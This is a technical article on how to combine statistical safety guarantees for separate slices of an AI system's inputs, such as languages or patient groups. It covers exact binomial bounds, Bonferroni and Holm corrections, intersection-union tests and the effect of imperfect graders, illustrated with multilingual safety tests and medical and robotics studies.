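# Combining safety guarantees for separate slices of inputs into one overall claim

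## Certifying a system one slice at a time

A statistical safety guarantee for an AI system is an upper limit on how often the system fails. Testers compute it from a finite number of trials and state it with the chance that it is wrong. They often produce separate guarantees for different parts of the system's inputs, such as each language in which people use a chatbot or each group of patients whose scans a classifier processes. The correct way to combine these guarantees into one statement about the whole system depends on what that statement is.

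A *slice* is a defined part of the input space that gets its own guarantee. (The literature also calls it a region, group, subgroup or stratum.) In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on systems built from several language models, the assessor divides the inputs into K non-overlapping slices using features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task or the evidence available for it. Within a slice, the assessor should have no reason to expect one input to be harder than another. The *mix* is the proportion of real inputs in each slice, written q_k for slice k.

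### Why an average is not enough

Suppose a system has 20 slices that each receive 5% of the inputs, and it fails on 0.1% of the inputs in 19 of them and on 10% in the last. Its overall failure rate is about 0.6%, which is under a limit of 1%, even though people in the last slice see a failure one time in ten. In a slice with only 1% of the inputs, the system could fail half the time and add just half a percentage point to the overall rate.

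Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of cases. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) therefore recommends evaluating every relevant subset independently, with enough images in each for a meaningful result. Tuning on pooled data carries the same risk. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) used one pooled threshold to decide whether a group of language models should answer or defer. Most subgroups did well, but on law questions and three reasoning tasks, only 71–81% of the answers given were correct.

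Safety tests of language models find similar gaps between languages. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, sent the same 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests (9.3%). Testing only in English would have missed all of these failures. Across the eight speech models in *RedVox* (2026), the rate of unsafe responses was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other languages, and one open model reached 28% in Spanish and French.

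Two results suggest that testers can't find the weak slices just by looking harder at less common languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reran an older multilingual test on 13 recent models and found that the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages (those with much and little training text) had shrunk to within ±1% for every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though a gap of one percentage point still matters when the limit is 1%. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. The weak slice is therefore hard to guess, which is a reason to test all of them.

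Developers still publish averages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a single rate of harmless responses to harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, which is 94.67%, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The accompanying text attributes most of the gap to one area, illegal substances, but a reader who saw only the two averages might infer a slight general decline.

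A slice's failure rate is still an average over the inputs in it, so slicing does not remove the problem. In Gaikwad's Yoruba tests, the model gave unsafe answers to 1 of 50 standard requests and 6 of 25 requests with added context. A single certificate for Yoruba would combine these two failure rates into one.

### Two probabilities

The *risk* of slice k, written r_k, is the true probability that the system fails on an input drawn from that slice. We can't observe it directly; we can only count failures in a test. The *risk limit* is the highest risk that counts as safe. Choosing it is a value judgement, and Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, complain that no major regulatory framework for AI, including the EU AI Act, states acceptable risk as a number. They want a public authority to set the limit before anyone runs a test. Otherwise, a developer could always pass by choosing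 the limit after seeing the results.

An *upper bound*, U_k, is a number computed from the test data that is at least r_k with a stated confidence. The bound can be wrong because the test inputs are drawn at random. Occasionally they miss the inputs on which the system fails, and the bound falls below the true risk. The *error allowance*, δ, is the permitted probability of such an error, and the confidence is 1 − δ. A *certificate* is the statement, at error allowance δ, that a slice's risk is at most a given number.

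"At most 1% risk, with 95% confidence" therefore contains two probabilities. The 1% limits the system's risk, meaning that in the long run no more than one input in a hundred from this slice leads to a failure. The other probability is δ, the 5% limit on the chance that the test gives a bound below the true risk. If a hundred laboratories each drew fresh inputs from the slice and computed a bound, about five at most should get one that is too low. Lowering δ makes the certificate more trustworthy but doesn't make the system safer.

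A 95% confidence level also doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular slice is safe. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that people commonly misread confidence intervals this way. Stating the probability that a slice is safe requires a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior belief about the risk. The symbols are also confusing. Levy and Perl use δ for the risk limit. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, do the same and use ε for the error allowance.

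### The bound for one slice

Suppose testers draw n independent inputs from a slice and the system fails on none of them. If the true risk is r, the system gets through one input with probability 1 − r and through all n with probability (1 − r)^n. A high risk makes a clean result unlikely. The exact bound, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound after its inventors, is the risk at which a clean result would have probability exactly δ:

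(1 − U)^n = δ, and so U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

The bound is false only if the true risk is above U, and at any such risk the probability of a clean test is below δ. When the system fails on some test inputs, the same argument applies with "this many failures or fewer" in place of "no failures". *COIN* (2025) contains a full proof. For δ = 5%, the formula is close to 3/n.

Failures raise the bound quickly. For 300 inputs at δ = 10%, a table in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives a bound of 0.8% with no failures, 1.3% with one and 3.1% with five.

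Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound, but it also covers graded harm scores between 0 and 1, while the exact bound covers only pass-or-fail results. It adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed failure rate, however few failures there were. For 300 clean tests at δ = 5%, it gives a bound of 7.1%, compared with 0.99% for the exact bound. At very low limits, it requires an impractical number of tests. Levy and Perl suggest using it to plan the sample for an aviation-style limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, which would take about 2.3 × 10^18 tests. The exact bound would need 4.6 billion, all of them clean.

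Li and Yu had too few skin cancer cases to certify that slice. Their system chose no harmful action in any of 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, but they could not certify its risk for that disease at 5%. Their upper bound on the risk was 21.6% (Hoeffding's would have been 34.8%), partly because they had to divide the error allowance among many tests. Even if this slice had a full 5% allowance, the bound would be 6.9%, and getting it under 5% would take 59 cases with no harmful actions. The claim about all severe cases together did pass.

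Researchers disagree about whether to use the exact bound. Everyone can agree to drop the textbook interval based on the normal distribution, which shrinks to zero width when there are no failures and so suggests certainty. Bowyer and colleagues find the exact interval too wide in practice and recommend either the Wilson interval, which is approximate, or a Bayesian interval. The argument for the exact interval, as given in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), is that the true confidence never drops below the stated level, which some regulators insist on.

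For certificates, the regulators have the better argument, because the Wilson bound can be wrong more often than the 5% allowed. After 300 tests without a failure, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 0.89%. A slice with a true risk of 0.9% passes all 300 tests 6.6% of the time, and the bound is then too low. The Bayesian bound with a uniform prior is close to the exact one here (0.990% against 0.994%).

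Testers can also express the same calculation as a hypothesis test. The *p-value* of a slice is the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed if the slice's risk were exactly at the limit. With no failures, it is (1 − limit)^n. The slice passes when its p-value is at most δ, which happens exactly when its upper bound is at most the limit. Some methods for combining slices use the bounds, and others use the p-values.

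### The running example

A developer tests a system on 20 slices, drawing 300 independent inputs from each, 6,000 in all, and sees no failures. The risk limit is 1% and the error allowance is 5%. The arithmetic is the same whether the slices are languages or road conditions.

For any one slice alone, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%, just under the 1% limit, and the p-value against that limit is 0.99^300 = 0.049, just under 0.05. The smallest failure-free sample that meets the limit is 299 inputs, and a single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. A stricter limit requires proportionally more tests. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap et al., 2026) calculates that getting below 0.1% takes 2,995 tests without a failure.

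The test rarely passes dangerous slices, but it also often fails safe ones. A slice with a true risk of 2% has only a 0.2% chance of getting through 300 inputs without a failure. That chance is 22% for a slice at 0.5%, half the limit, and 74% for one at 0.1%. A slice without a certificate may well be safe, but the testers have too little data to show it.

### Assumptions

All of this assumes, until a later section drops these conditions, that the developer fixes the system and the slices before testing. "The system" here means one exact configuration, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator puts before the user's messages). Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests with no system prompt and to 99.53% with the one used on claude.ai, so the same model's failure rate differed more than tenfold between the two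 configurations.

The test inputs must be drawn independently from the slice as it will occur in use, and the testers must fix the number of inputs beforehand. Mandap and colleagues warn that test documents with a common author or ancestor prompt can break independence, and that stopping a test in response to its results calls for a different procedure. If the 300 inputs were really 30 prompts in ten paraphrases each, and the system treated all ten alike, the effective sample size would be 30 and the bound would rise to 9.5%. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, cautions that assumptions about input distributions may not hold in practice.

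Finally, the testers must recognise failures correctly. In Gaikwad's experiment another language model labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the six labelled unsafe that produced the highest Yoruba figure. Anthropic deliberately grades conservatively, counting some answers as failures for their procedural detail even where they discourage drug use. Counting safe answers as failures only raises the bound, but missing real failures lowers it, and a larger sample does not correct that error.

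### What people claim from such data

*New Report*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST about its guidance on AI evaluation, says that common benchmark analyses conflate different notions of performance, among other faults. This is easy to do with sliced data, because at least five different claims sound like "we tested the slices and the system is safe". The last column of the table applies each claim to the system described earlier, with 19 equally common slices at 0.1% risk and one at 10%.

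| Overall claim | Meaning | With one slice at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The average risk is low | The risk over all inputs, weighted by the mix, is within the limit | True (0.6%) |
| The worst slice is acceptable | The highest r_k is within the limit | False |
| Each slice meets its own bound | r_k is at most U_k for all slices at once | True if the bad slice's bound is at least 10% |
| The slices on this list passed | Every slice on the list has a risk within the limit | True if the list omits the bad slice |
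| Most slices on this list are safe | Only a small share of the listed slices exceed the limit | True for the full list of 20 |

Each claim needs its own rule for combining the slices, and some rules require more data than others. The calculation above is not enough for the third claim, because the 5% error allowance covers one certificate and the developer in the running example wants to issue 20.

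## The union bound and its cost

Suppose all 20 slices in the running example have a risk just above 1%, so that any certificate at 1% would be false. A test with a 5% error allowance wrongly passes such a slice about 5% of the time. If the 20 tests are independent, the probability of issuing no false certificates is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The probability that at least one unsafe slice gets a certificate is therefore about 64%.

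Statisticians call the probability of issuing at least one false certificate the *family-wise error rate*. Anyone who claims that each slice meets its own bound must keep this rate at or below δ. The bounds are then *simultaneous*, meaning that they all hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) notes that clinical trials face the same problem when they compare several doses of a drug.

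### The proof and the Bonferroni rule

The *union bound* is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities:

P(A_1 or A_2 or … or A_K) ≤ P(A_1) + P(A_2) + … + P(A_K).

The proof uses N, the number of events that occur. Event k adds 1 to N with probability P(A_k) and otherwise adds nothing, so the average of N is the sum on the right. N is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever any event occurs, so its average is at least the probability on the left. Averages add whether or not the events are independent, so the proof still works if slices overlap and share test inputs.

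Now let A_k be the event that the upper bound for slice k falls below the slice's true risk. If each slice gets an error allowance of δ/K, the K probabilities add up to at most δ, and so the family-wise error rate is at most δ. This is the *Bonferroni* rule. In the running example each slice gets 5%/20 = 0.25%, and the upper bound becomes

1 − 0.0025^(1/300) = 1.98%.

The developer can now state with 95% confidence that every slice has a risk of at most 1.98%. But the developer can't certify any slice at 1%, even though the system never failed, because each p-value is 0.049 and the Bonferroni correction requires 0.0025 or less. To certify every slice at 1%, the developer needs 597 failure-free inputs per slice instead of 299, or 11,940 in all. A slice with one failure needs 818 inputs.

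The extra data lets a developer pick out any slice and rely on its bound. A developer who needs only a single verdict on the worst slice does not have to divide δ, and one who accepts a known share of false certificates can issue more certificates overall.

### Refinements

If the tests are independent, the exact allowance per slice is 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/K), which is the *Šidák* rule. In the running example, this raises the allowance from Bonferroni's 0.25% to 0.256% and lowers the upper bound from 1.98% to 1.97%. At δ = 5%, the Šidák allowance is never more than 2.6% larger than Bonferroni's for any number of slices. The union bound is therefore only slightly conservative when the tests are independent, but it is very conservative when they tend to err together. If all 20 tests always erred at the same time, the family-wise error rate under Bonferroni would be 0.25%, a twentieth of what the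 developer allowed.

Holm's procedure never issues fewer certificates than Bonferroni and sometimes issues more. Testers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, compare the smallest with δ/K, the next with δ/(K − 1) and so on up to δ, and stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Every slice before the stop gets a certificate. The probability of certifying any unsafe slice is still at most δ. If m slices are unsafe, at most K − m safe slices can pass before the first unsafe one, so an unsafe slice can pass first only if its p-value is at most δ/m. By the union bound, the probability that any of the m unsafe slices has a p-value that low is at most m × δ/m = δ.

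Holm doesn't help in the running example, because even the smallest p-value is too large to pass. It helps when some slices have more data than others. If 19 slices had 597 failure-free inputs each and the last had 299, Holm would certify all 20 and Bonferroni only 19. This gain applies only to pass-or-fail certificates at a preset limit and doesn't change the 20 upper bounds.

Hartog and Lei derive Holm's procedure from a more general principle, closed testing. Testers certify a slice only if, for every set of slices that includes it, they can reject the hypothesis that all the slices in the set are unsafe. Any method that controls the family-wise error rate and can't be uniformly improved is a closed testing procedure.

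The slices can have different allowances, as long as these add up to δ and the testers fix them before seeing the results. A slice with little data can get a larger one. In the running example, a certificate at 1% needs an allowance of 4.9%, so the developer could issue only one such certificate. The developer would have to name its slice in advance, because choosing the slice after seeing the results would bring back the original problem.

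Testers can also run every test at the full error allowance δ if they work through a list in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. They then certify an unsafe item only if the first unsafe item on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Basu (2026) used this method in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* to choose among 100 confidence thresholds for a system that answers only when it is confident enough. The system answered 94.0% of queries, compared with 73.8% when δ was divided by 100.

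With slices in a fixed order, all 20 in the running example would pass at 1%, but the developer would have been lucky. If every slice had a true risk of 0.1%, each would have a 74% chance of a clean record, and on average the procedure would certify only about three slices before the first failure ended it. Thresholds suit this method better because they have a natural order, from strictest to loosest.

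The developer must also fix δ itself in advance. Hartog and Lei show that Holm's procedure with ordinary p-values loses its guarantee if people choose δ after looking at the data, for example by taking the lowest level at which something passes. They build tests from e-values, another measure of evidence, and these tests keep a form of the guarantee even when people choose δ this way. They acknowledge that with fixed sample sizes, these tests can be much weaker than tests based on p-values.

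### Two separate costs

A slice with no failures passes under Bonferroni if (1 − limit)^n ≤ δ/K. The number of inputs it needs is therefore about

n ≈ ln(K/δ) / limit.

The number of slices appears inside a logarithm, so the correction grows slowly. The total grows much faster, because every slice needs its own n inputs. For a risk limit of 0.1% and δ = 5%, the exact numbers are:

| Slices | Failure-free inputs per slice | Total | Total without the correction |
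|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| 20 | 5,989 | 119,780 | 59,900 |
| 1,000 | 9,899 | 9,899,000 | 2,995,000 |

Going from 20 slices to 1,000 increases the data needed per slice by 65% and the total data needed 83-fold. With 1,000 slices, the union bound correction multiplies the total by 3.3, while collecting fresh data for every slice multiplies it by 1,000. A better correction could reduce the total by at most a factor of 3.3.

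Longer tests are also more likely to produce a failure. A slice with a risk of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, has a 74% chance of no failures in 2,995 inputs and a 37% chance of none in 9,899.

Without the correction, the family-wise error rate over five groups can be as high as 5δ, though a single experiment may not reveal any harm. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) compared results with and without the correction on five nested groups of questions from the ARC benchmark. With the correction, the model answered 47.8% of the questions, at a measured risk of 1.8%. Without it, the model answered 58.4%, at a measured risk of 2.6%, which was still safe. (The paper withdraws an earlier report of a much larger gap, which came from a faulty comparison.) This result is weak evidence against the correction, because one experiment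 that turns out well gives little information about how often such experiments turn out badly.

### Too little data per slice

Both drawbacks affected Li and Yu's clinical study, in which squamous-cell carcinoma received no certificate. They start from a trained image classifier and build many candidate policies, each of which turns an image into a set of possible diagnoses and an action, such as a biopsy. They use a third of the calibration data to build the candidates, another third to test whether the sets contain the true diagnosis often enough, and the last third to test how often severe cases get a harmful action.

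For skin lesions, Li and Yu had 336 candidates and ran four tests on each. One test covered the diagnoses, and the other three covered harmful actions among all severe cases, among melanomas and among squamous-cell carcinomas. They divided a 5% error allowance equally across the 1,344 tests, which left 0.0037% for each. The bounds therefore hold for all the candidates at once, so they could choose one after seeing the results.

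With that allowance, 42 carcinoma cases without an error gave the upper bound of 21.6% on the error rate. Dividing the 5% failure probability among just the 336 candidates would have lowered the bound to 18.9%. With 1,344 tests, certifying an error rate of at most 5% required 199 error-free cases, 3.4 times the 59 required for a single test.

At the 5% limit, Li and Yu certified the claim about melanoma, with 302 cases and a bound of 4.88%. At 1% they certified neither disease-specific claim, and none of their three image collections got an overall certificate. In the collection of retinal photographs, the chosen policy made no harmful errors in 65 severe cases, but the bound was still 13.2%.

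Li and Yu also tried testing fewer candidates. For chest X-rays, cutting the list from 2,394 candidates to one reduced the number of error-free severe cases needed at 1% from 1,233 to 459, which was still more than the 366 they had. The cut also removed a better policy. The remaining candidate took four harmful actions in those 366 cases, while the policy chosen from the full list took two.

Basu's study had too little data to certify most slices, even without any correction across them. The system was a personal assistant that reuses a stored response when its classifier is confident about what the user wants, called the intent. For each intent, Basu wanted a separate guarantee, with 90% confidence, that at most 10% of queries get a wrong stored response. Of the eight intents in MASSIVE, a dataset of such queries, only calendar checks passed. That intent had 167 calibration examples, while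 the other seven had between 32 and 78. None of the 20 intents in a second dataset passed, and the largest had 16 examples.

Basu gave every intent the full 10% allowance, so the union bound across intents can't explain these failures. The choice of inequality explains some of them. Basu's rule of thumb that an intent needs about 120 examples comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With the exact bound, 22 examples without a wrong response are enough for one intent, and 42 per intent are enough even if the eight intents share the allowance. Some of the seven intents that failed might have passed with the exact bound, at least at strict confidence thresholds. But if all eight had passed with the full 10% allowance each, the union bound would have guaranteed only 20% confidence in the whole set.

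K in these formulas is the number of statements, which can be larger than the number of slices. *Certified Domain-Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* (Manoharan, 2026) proves an upper limit on how often a search system returns documents from the wrong subject area. The system must guess the subject of each query, so the certificate for one subject depends on three estimates: how often the system misassigns that subject's queries, how many of the queries assigned to it belong elsewhere, and how many wrong documents they retrieve. Each estimate can be too low, so each needs a share of δ, and four subjects need at least 12 shares.

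### Adding up risk within one task

So far, we have applied the union bound to errors in the certificates. It also applies to failures of the system itself when one task takes the system through several slices. Suppose a delivery robot crosses 20 regions on each run and has a 0.99% risk of failing in each one, which is within a 1% limit per region. The probability that it fails somewhere on the run can still be as high as the sum, 19.8%.

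To keep the risk of the whole run under 1%, the developer needs the 20 regions' risks to add up to at most 1%, for example 0.05% each. Certifying each region at 0.05% under Bonferroni takes 11,980 failure-free tests per region, or almost 240,000 in all.

Separate tests of the regions also miss how one region affects the next. Testers draw inputs for region 14 independently, but in a real run those inputs depend on what the robot did in the first 13. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found such an effect in language models working through long tasks. The more errors the researchers inserted into the record of a model's earlier steps, the less accurate the model was at step 100.

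The union bound tolerates this dependence, but each term in the sum must be the probability that a real run fails in that region. The dangerous mistakes are too small to count as failures but still put the system in situations that the testers never sampled. A mistake that does count as a failure can't make the total worse, because the run has already failed.

Testing whole runs avoids both problems. If the robot completes 299 independent runs without a failure, the developer can certify a risk of at most 1% per run, which accounts for any dependence between regions. But this certificate covers only the kind of run tested, whereas bounds for separate regions can be reused for new routes if the routes don't change what happens inside each region.

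In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) keep the regions but sample whole runs. One of their two test systems is a one-tenth-scale racing car that estimates its position on the track using a laser scanner and a neural network. They collected 4,000 runs through a turn and divided the track into up to nine regions. For each region, they recorded the largest perception error in each run and used 1,000 of the runs to compute an error bound that a new run exceeds with at most a chosen probability.

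These probabilities add up to 5%, so by the union bound, a new run stays within the error bounds throughout with probability at least 95%. This holds even if the errors within a run are correlated, because each run supplies only one observation per region. Geng and colleagues then calculated every position the car could reach if its perception errors stayed within the bounds. With five or more regions, the car always kept at least 20 cm from the walls. The 5% limits the share of runs that break the error bounds, so it is closer to a risk limit than to δ.

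In 2,000 test runs, between 96.6% and 97.7% stayed within the bounds, depending on how the researchers divided the track. They attribute the excess over 95% to the conservatism of the union bound. In their other system, a simulated car that has to climb a hill, 94.7% to 96.1% of runs stayed within the bounds, so the union bound added very little conservatism there. They also used a search algorithm to divide the 5% unequally among the regions. In the racing car's nine-region version, this shrank the total area of reachable positions by less than 2%.

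### What the error allowance leaves out

For a set of certificates, δ covers only sampling error, which comes from the random choice of test inputs, and not every source of doubt. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues stress in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* that a verified guarantee is void when the system meets circumstances that violate its assumptions. Statistical guarantees are also void when their assumptions are violated.

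A faulty grader can violate the assumptions in every slice at once. Suppose each of the 20 slices has a risk of 2%, and the grader, often another language model, doesn't recognise the kind of failure involved. All 6,000 tests then look clean, and all 20 upper bounds are too low, even at 1.98%. This happens every time, whatever the value of δ.

Graders have blind spots of this kind. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared a response grader with human labels on 5,000 responses. The grader missed 76 of the 146 responses that people had marked as harmful. In 63 of those 76, the harmful content had an educational or explanatory framing, which could turn up in any language or on any topic. If a grader catches only 48% of failures in every slice, 300 clean tests support a bound of 2.1% for a single slice instead of 0.99%, and a simultaneous bound of 4.1% instead of 1.98%. The true risk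 could be even higher where most failures have the framing that the grader tends to miss.

Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for this equivalent number, given n judges, is n/(1 + (n − 1) × correlation), so a panel of any size with that correlation is equivalent to fewer than five independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.4 independent ones.

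Better models don't solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Graders' accuracy also varies by subject. The six judges in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. A grader's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to correct the certificates of separate slices.

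Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose measuring the grader's errors on a small set of human-labelled answers and moving the pass mark accordingly. If the grader flags a share TPR of real failures and a share FPR of harmless answers, then a system exactly at the risk limit gets flagged at the rate

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × limit.

The system passes if its flagged rate is below this number by a margin that allows for the uncertainty in all the estimates.

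At low risk limits, this correction needs a very good grader. The grader that missed 76 harmful responses also flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. It would flag 5.2% of the answers from a system with a risk of 1%, and 4.8% of those from a perfect system. To tell these two systems apart, testers must know the false-alarm rate very precisely. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, a perfect system would need about 6,500 human-labelled harmless answers for an even chance of passing, even with unlimited machine-graded answers. If people graded the test directly, 299 answers would be enough. The method is better suited to looser limits, such as the 25% in one of the paper's illustrations.

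Testers can at least include the grader in their account of what might go wrong. Ruchkin and colleagues estimate the probability that each assumption holds and combine the estimates, for example by multiplying them, which relies on a form of independence. The union bound needs none. With δ = 5% and a 10% chance that the grader has a serious blind spot, the probability of at least one false certificate is at most 15%. (This is a rough budget, since δ is a frequency over repeated tests and the 10% is a judgement.)

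The two parts of that 15% differ in how many false certificates they can cause on average. Under Bonferroni, sampling error causes an average of at most 0.05 false certificates among the 20. A blind spot can make all 20 false at once, so a 10% chance of one can cause an average of up to two.

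## One verdict on the worst slice

After 6,000 tests without a failure, the developer in the running example could not certify any slice at 1% under Bonferroni. But the same data support the claim that no slice has a risk above 1%, with 95% confidence and no correction for the number of slices, provided the developer makes that claim only if every slice passes its own test at the full 5% allowance. All 20 slices passed, each with a p-value of 0.049.

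Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*. Berger (1980) proposed it for quality control in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, which the journal Technometrics published in 1982. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer should accept upholstery fabric only if it meets separate standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. Li, Sinks and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* that tests of generic drugs use the same principle. A manufacturer must show that the body's exposure to the generic drug is between 80% and 125% of its exposure to the original, and tests each limit at the full error allowance.

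### Berger's argument

The proof has three steps.

1. If the claim is false, at least one slice has a risk above the limit. Pick one of them, say slice 7. The true risks alone determine this choice, so it is fixed before anyone draws test data.
2. The developer makes the claim only if every slice passes, so slice 7 must pass.
3. Slice 7 is unsafe, so it passes its own test with probability at most δ.

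The probability of making a false claim is therefore at most δ, however many slices there are and whether or not the tests are independent.

Extra unsafe slices make a false claim less likely. If all 20 slices had a risk just above 1%, the probability that they all pass would be only about 10^−26. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) notes that with two unsafe slices and independent tests, the probability that both pass is at most δ².

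The dangerous case is a single slice just over the limit among 19 very good ones. Berger proves that the error probability can then come arbitrarily close to δ. In the running example, a slice with a risk of just over 1% among 19 perfect slices would lead to a false claim 4.9% of the time. The developer therefore can't relax the individual tests on the grounds that passing all 20 is hard.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) applies the test to new versions of AI models. An update is released only if the data show that, on every slice, any drop in performance from the current model is within a set tolerance. Otherwise the current model stays in place. In one simulation with 32 slices, the update was slightly beyond the tolerance on a single slice. The test released this harmful update in 2.6% of trials, and the rate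 stayed below 5% when the slices shared half or all of their random variation.

### A bound on the highest risk

The developer can also compute an upper bound on the worst slice's risk without setting a limit first. It is the largest of the 20 uncorrected upper bounds. To see why, let slice j be the one with the highest true risk. Its own bound U_j is at least r_j with probability at least 1 − δ. The largest of the bounds can't be smaller than U_j, so

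P(max U_k ≥ max r_k) ≥ P(U_j ≥ r_j) ≥ 1 − δ.

In the running example, all 20 bounds are 0.99%, so the developer can state with 95% confidence that no slice has a risk above 0.99%. Since an average can't exceed its largest term, the same bound applies to the average risk, whatever the mix of slices.

The bound for the worst slice must be the largest of all the U_k, which may not belong to the slice with the highest observed failure rate. Suppose one slice has one failure in 300 inputs and another has none in 50. The first looks worse, but its bound is about 1.6%, while the second's is 5.8% because it has so little data. The bound for the worst slice is therefore 5.8%.

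Li, Fan and Yang (2026), in *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies*, prove the mirror image of this result for clinical trials. To test whether a treatment helps under every reasonable ranking of patients' outcomes, they compute a lower bound on the benefit for each ranking and report the smallest. They simulated trials with six such analyses and an error allowance of 2.5%. The method wrongly claimed a benefit in 2.3–2.5% of trials when one analysis was slightly unfavourable and the other five were favourable, but in only 0.6–0.8% when the treatment had no effect in any of the six.

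### What Bonferroni buys

"No slice exceeds 0.99%" implies that slice 7 doesn't exceed 0.99%, and the developer may tell that slice's users this. Bonferroni supported only 1.98% for the same slice. Both results are correct, because the methods differ in what they let the developer claim when the data turn out worse. Under Bonferroni, each slice keeps the bound that its own data support, whatever happens in the others. The intersection-union test supports only a single statement about all the slices together, so if one slice fails its test, the developer can't make that statement for any of them.

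Suppose one slice fails on 30 of its 300 inputs and the other 19 have no failures. The bound on the worst slice rises to about 13%, and with this method the developer can't say anything stronger about the 19 clean slices. Under Bonferroni, each clean slice still has a bound of 1.98%. If the worst slice has one failure, the uncorrected maximum is about 1.6%, which is lower than the Bonferroni bound for every slice. With two failures it is 2.1%, so Bonferroni gives a lower bound for the clean slices.

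If the tests are independent, as they are in the running example, the developer can get some of both. Hochberg's procedure uses the same thresholds as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value. If that p-value is at most δ, every slice gets a certificate. Otherwise the procedure compares the next largest with δ/2, the next with δ/3 and so on, until a p-value meets its threshold. That slice and all those with smaller p-values then get certificates. In the running example, all 20 slices would pass at 1%. But a single failure in one slice would leave the other 19 with p-values of 0.049 against a threshold of 0.025, and none would pass.

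### How testers lose the guarantee

The second step of the proof fails if a developer ignores one failed test in 20 on the grounds that safe slices sometimes fail by bad luck. An unsafe slice then no longer has to pass, so one that fails on half its inputs would be accepted whenever the other 19 slices passed.

The first step of the argument no longer holds if the developer admits that one slice failed and claims only that the other 19 are safe, even though this seems more honest. The data then determine which slices the claim covers, so nobody can say before the test which unsafe slice would have to pass for the claim to be false. Suppose two slices each have a risk of just over 1% and the other 18 are perfect. The developer makes a false claim if either unsafe slice passes, which happens with probability 9.6%, almost twice the allowance. The same problem arises if the developer blocks the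 failed slice in deployment and certifies the system for the remaining inputs.

A developer who wants to keep the certificates for the slices that pass must correct for all the slices tested, including those that fail. Because Li and Yu do this, they can withhold a failed subgroup's certificate without weakening the others. The developer could also name the 19 slices before testing, or test them again on fresh data.

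If the developer repairs the failed slice and tests it again on the same inputs, the third step no longer holds. An unsafe slice passes with probability at most δ only if the system doesn't depend on the test data. A repair that only blocks the exact prompts that caused the failures is certain to pass the second test.

Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a repair as a new attempt, which needs new data or a sequential design fixed in advance. Even with new data, a second attempt gives an unsafe system another chance to pass. If each attempt allows a 5% probability of a false claim, the overall probability can reach almost 10%. The developer could plan for two attempts at 2.5% each, which would take 368 failure-free inputs per slice instead of 299. The second attempt has to cover all 20 slices, since a repair to one can cause failures in another.

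The same problem arises when developers test many versions of a system and release one that passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidate models, all harmful. Testing each at the full 5% allowance and releasing any that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the allowance by the number of candidates cut that rate to 3.0%. They didn't also have to divide the allowance by the number of slices, because each candidate had to pass in every slice.

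The developer can set a different risk limit for each slice, as long as every limit is set before testing. A slice is then unsafe if its risk exceeds its own limit, and the proof holds without changes. In Berger's example, a fabric has nine standards, including a breaking strength of 50 pounds and 15,000 cycles of abrasion.

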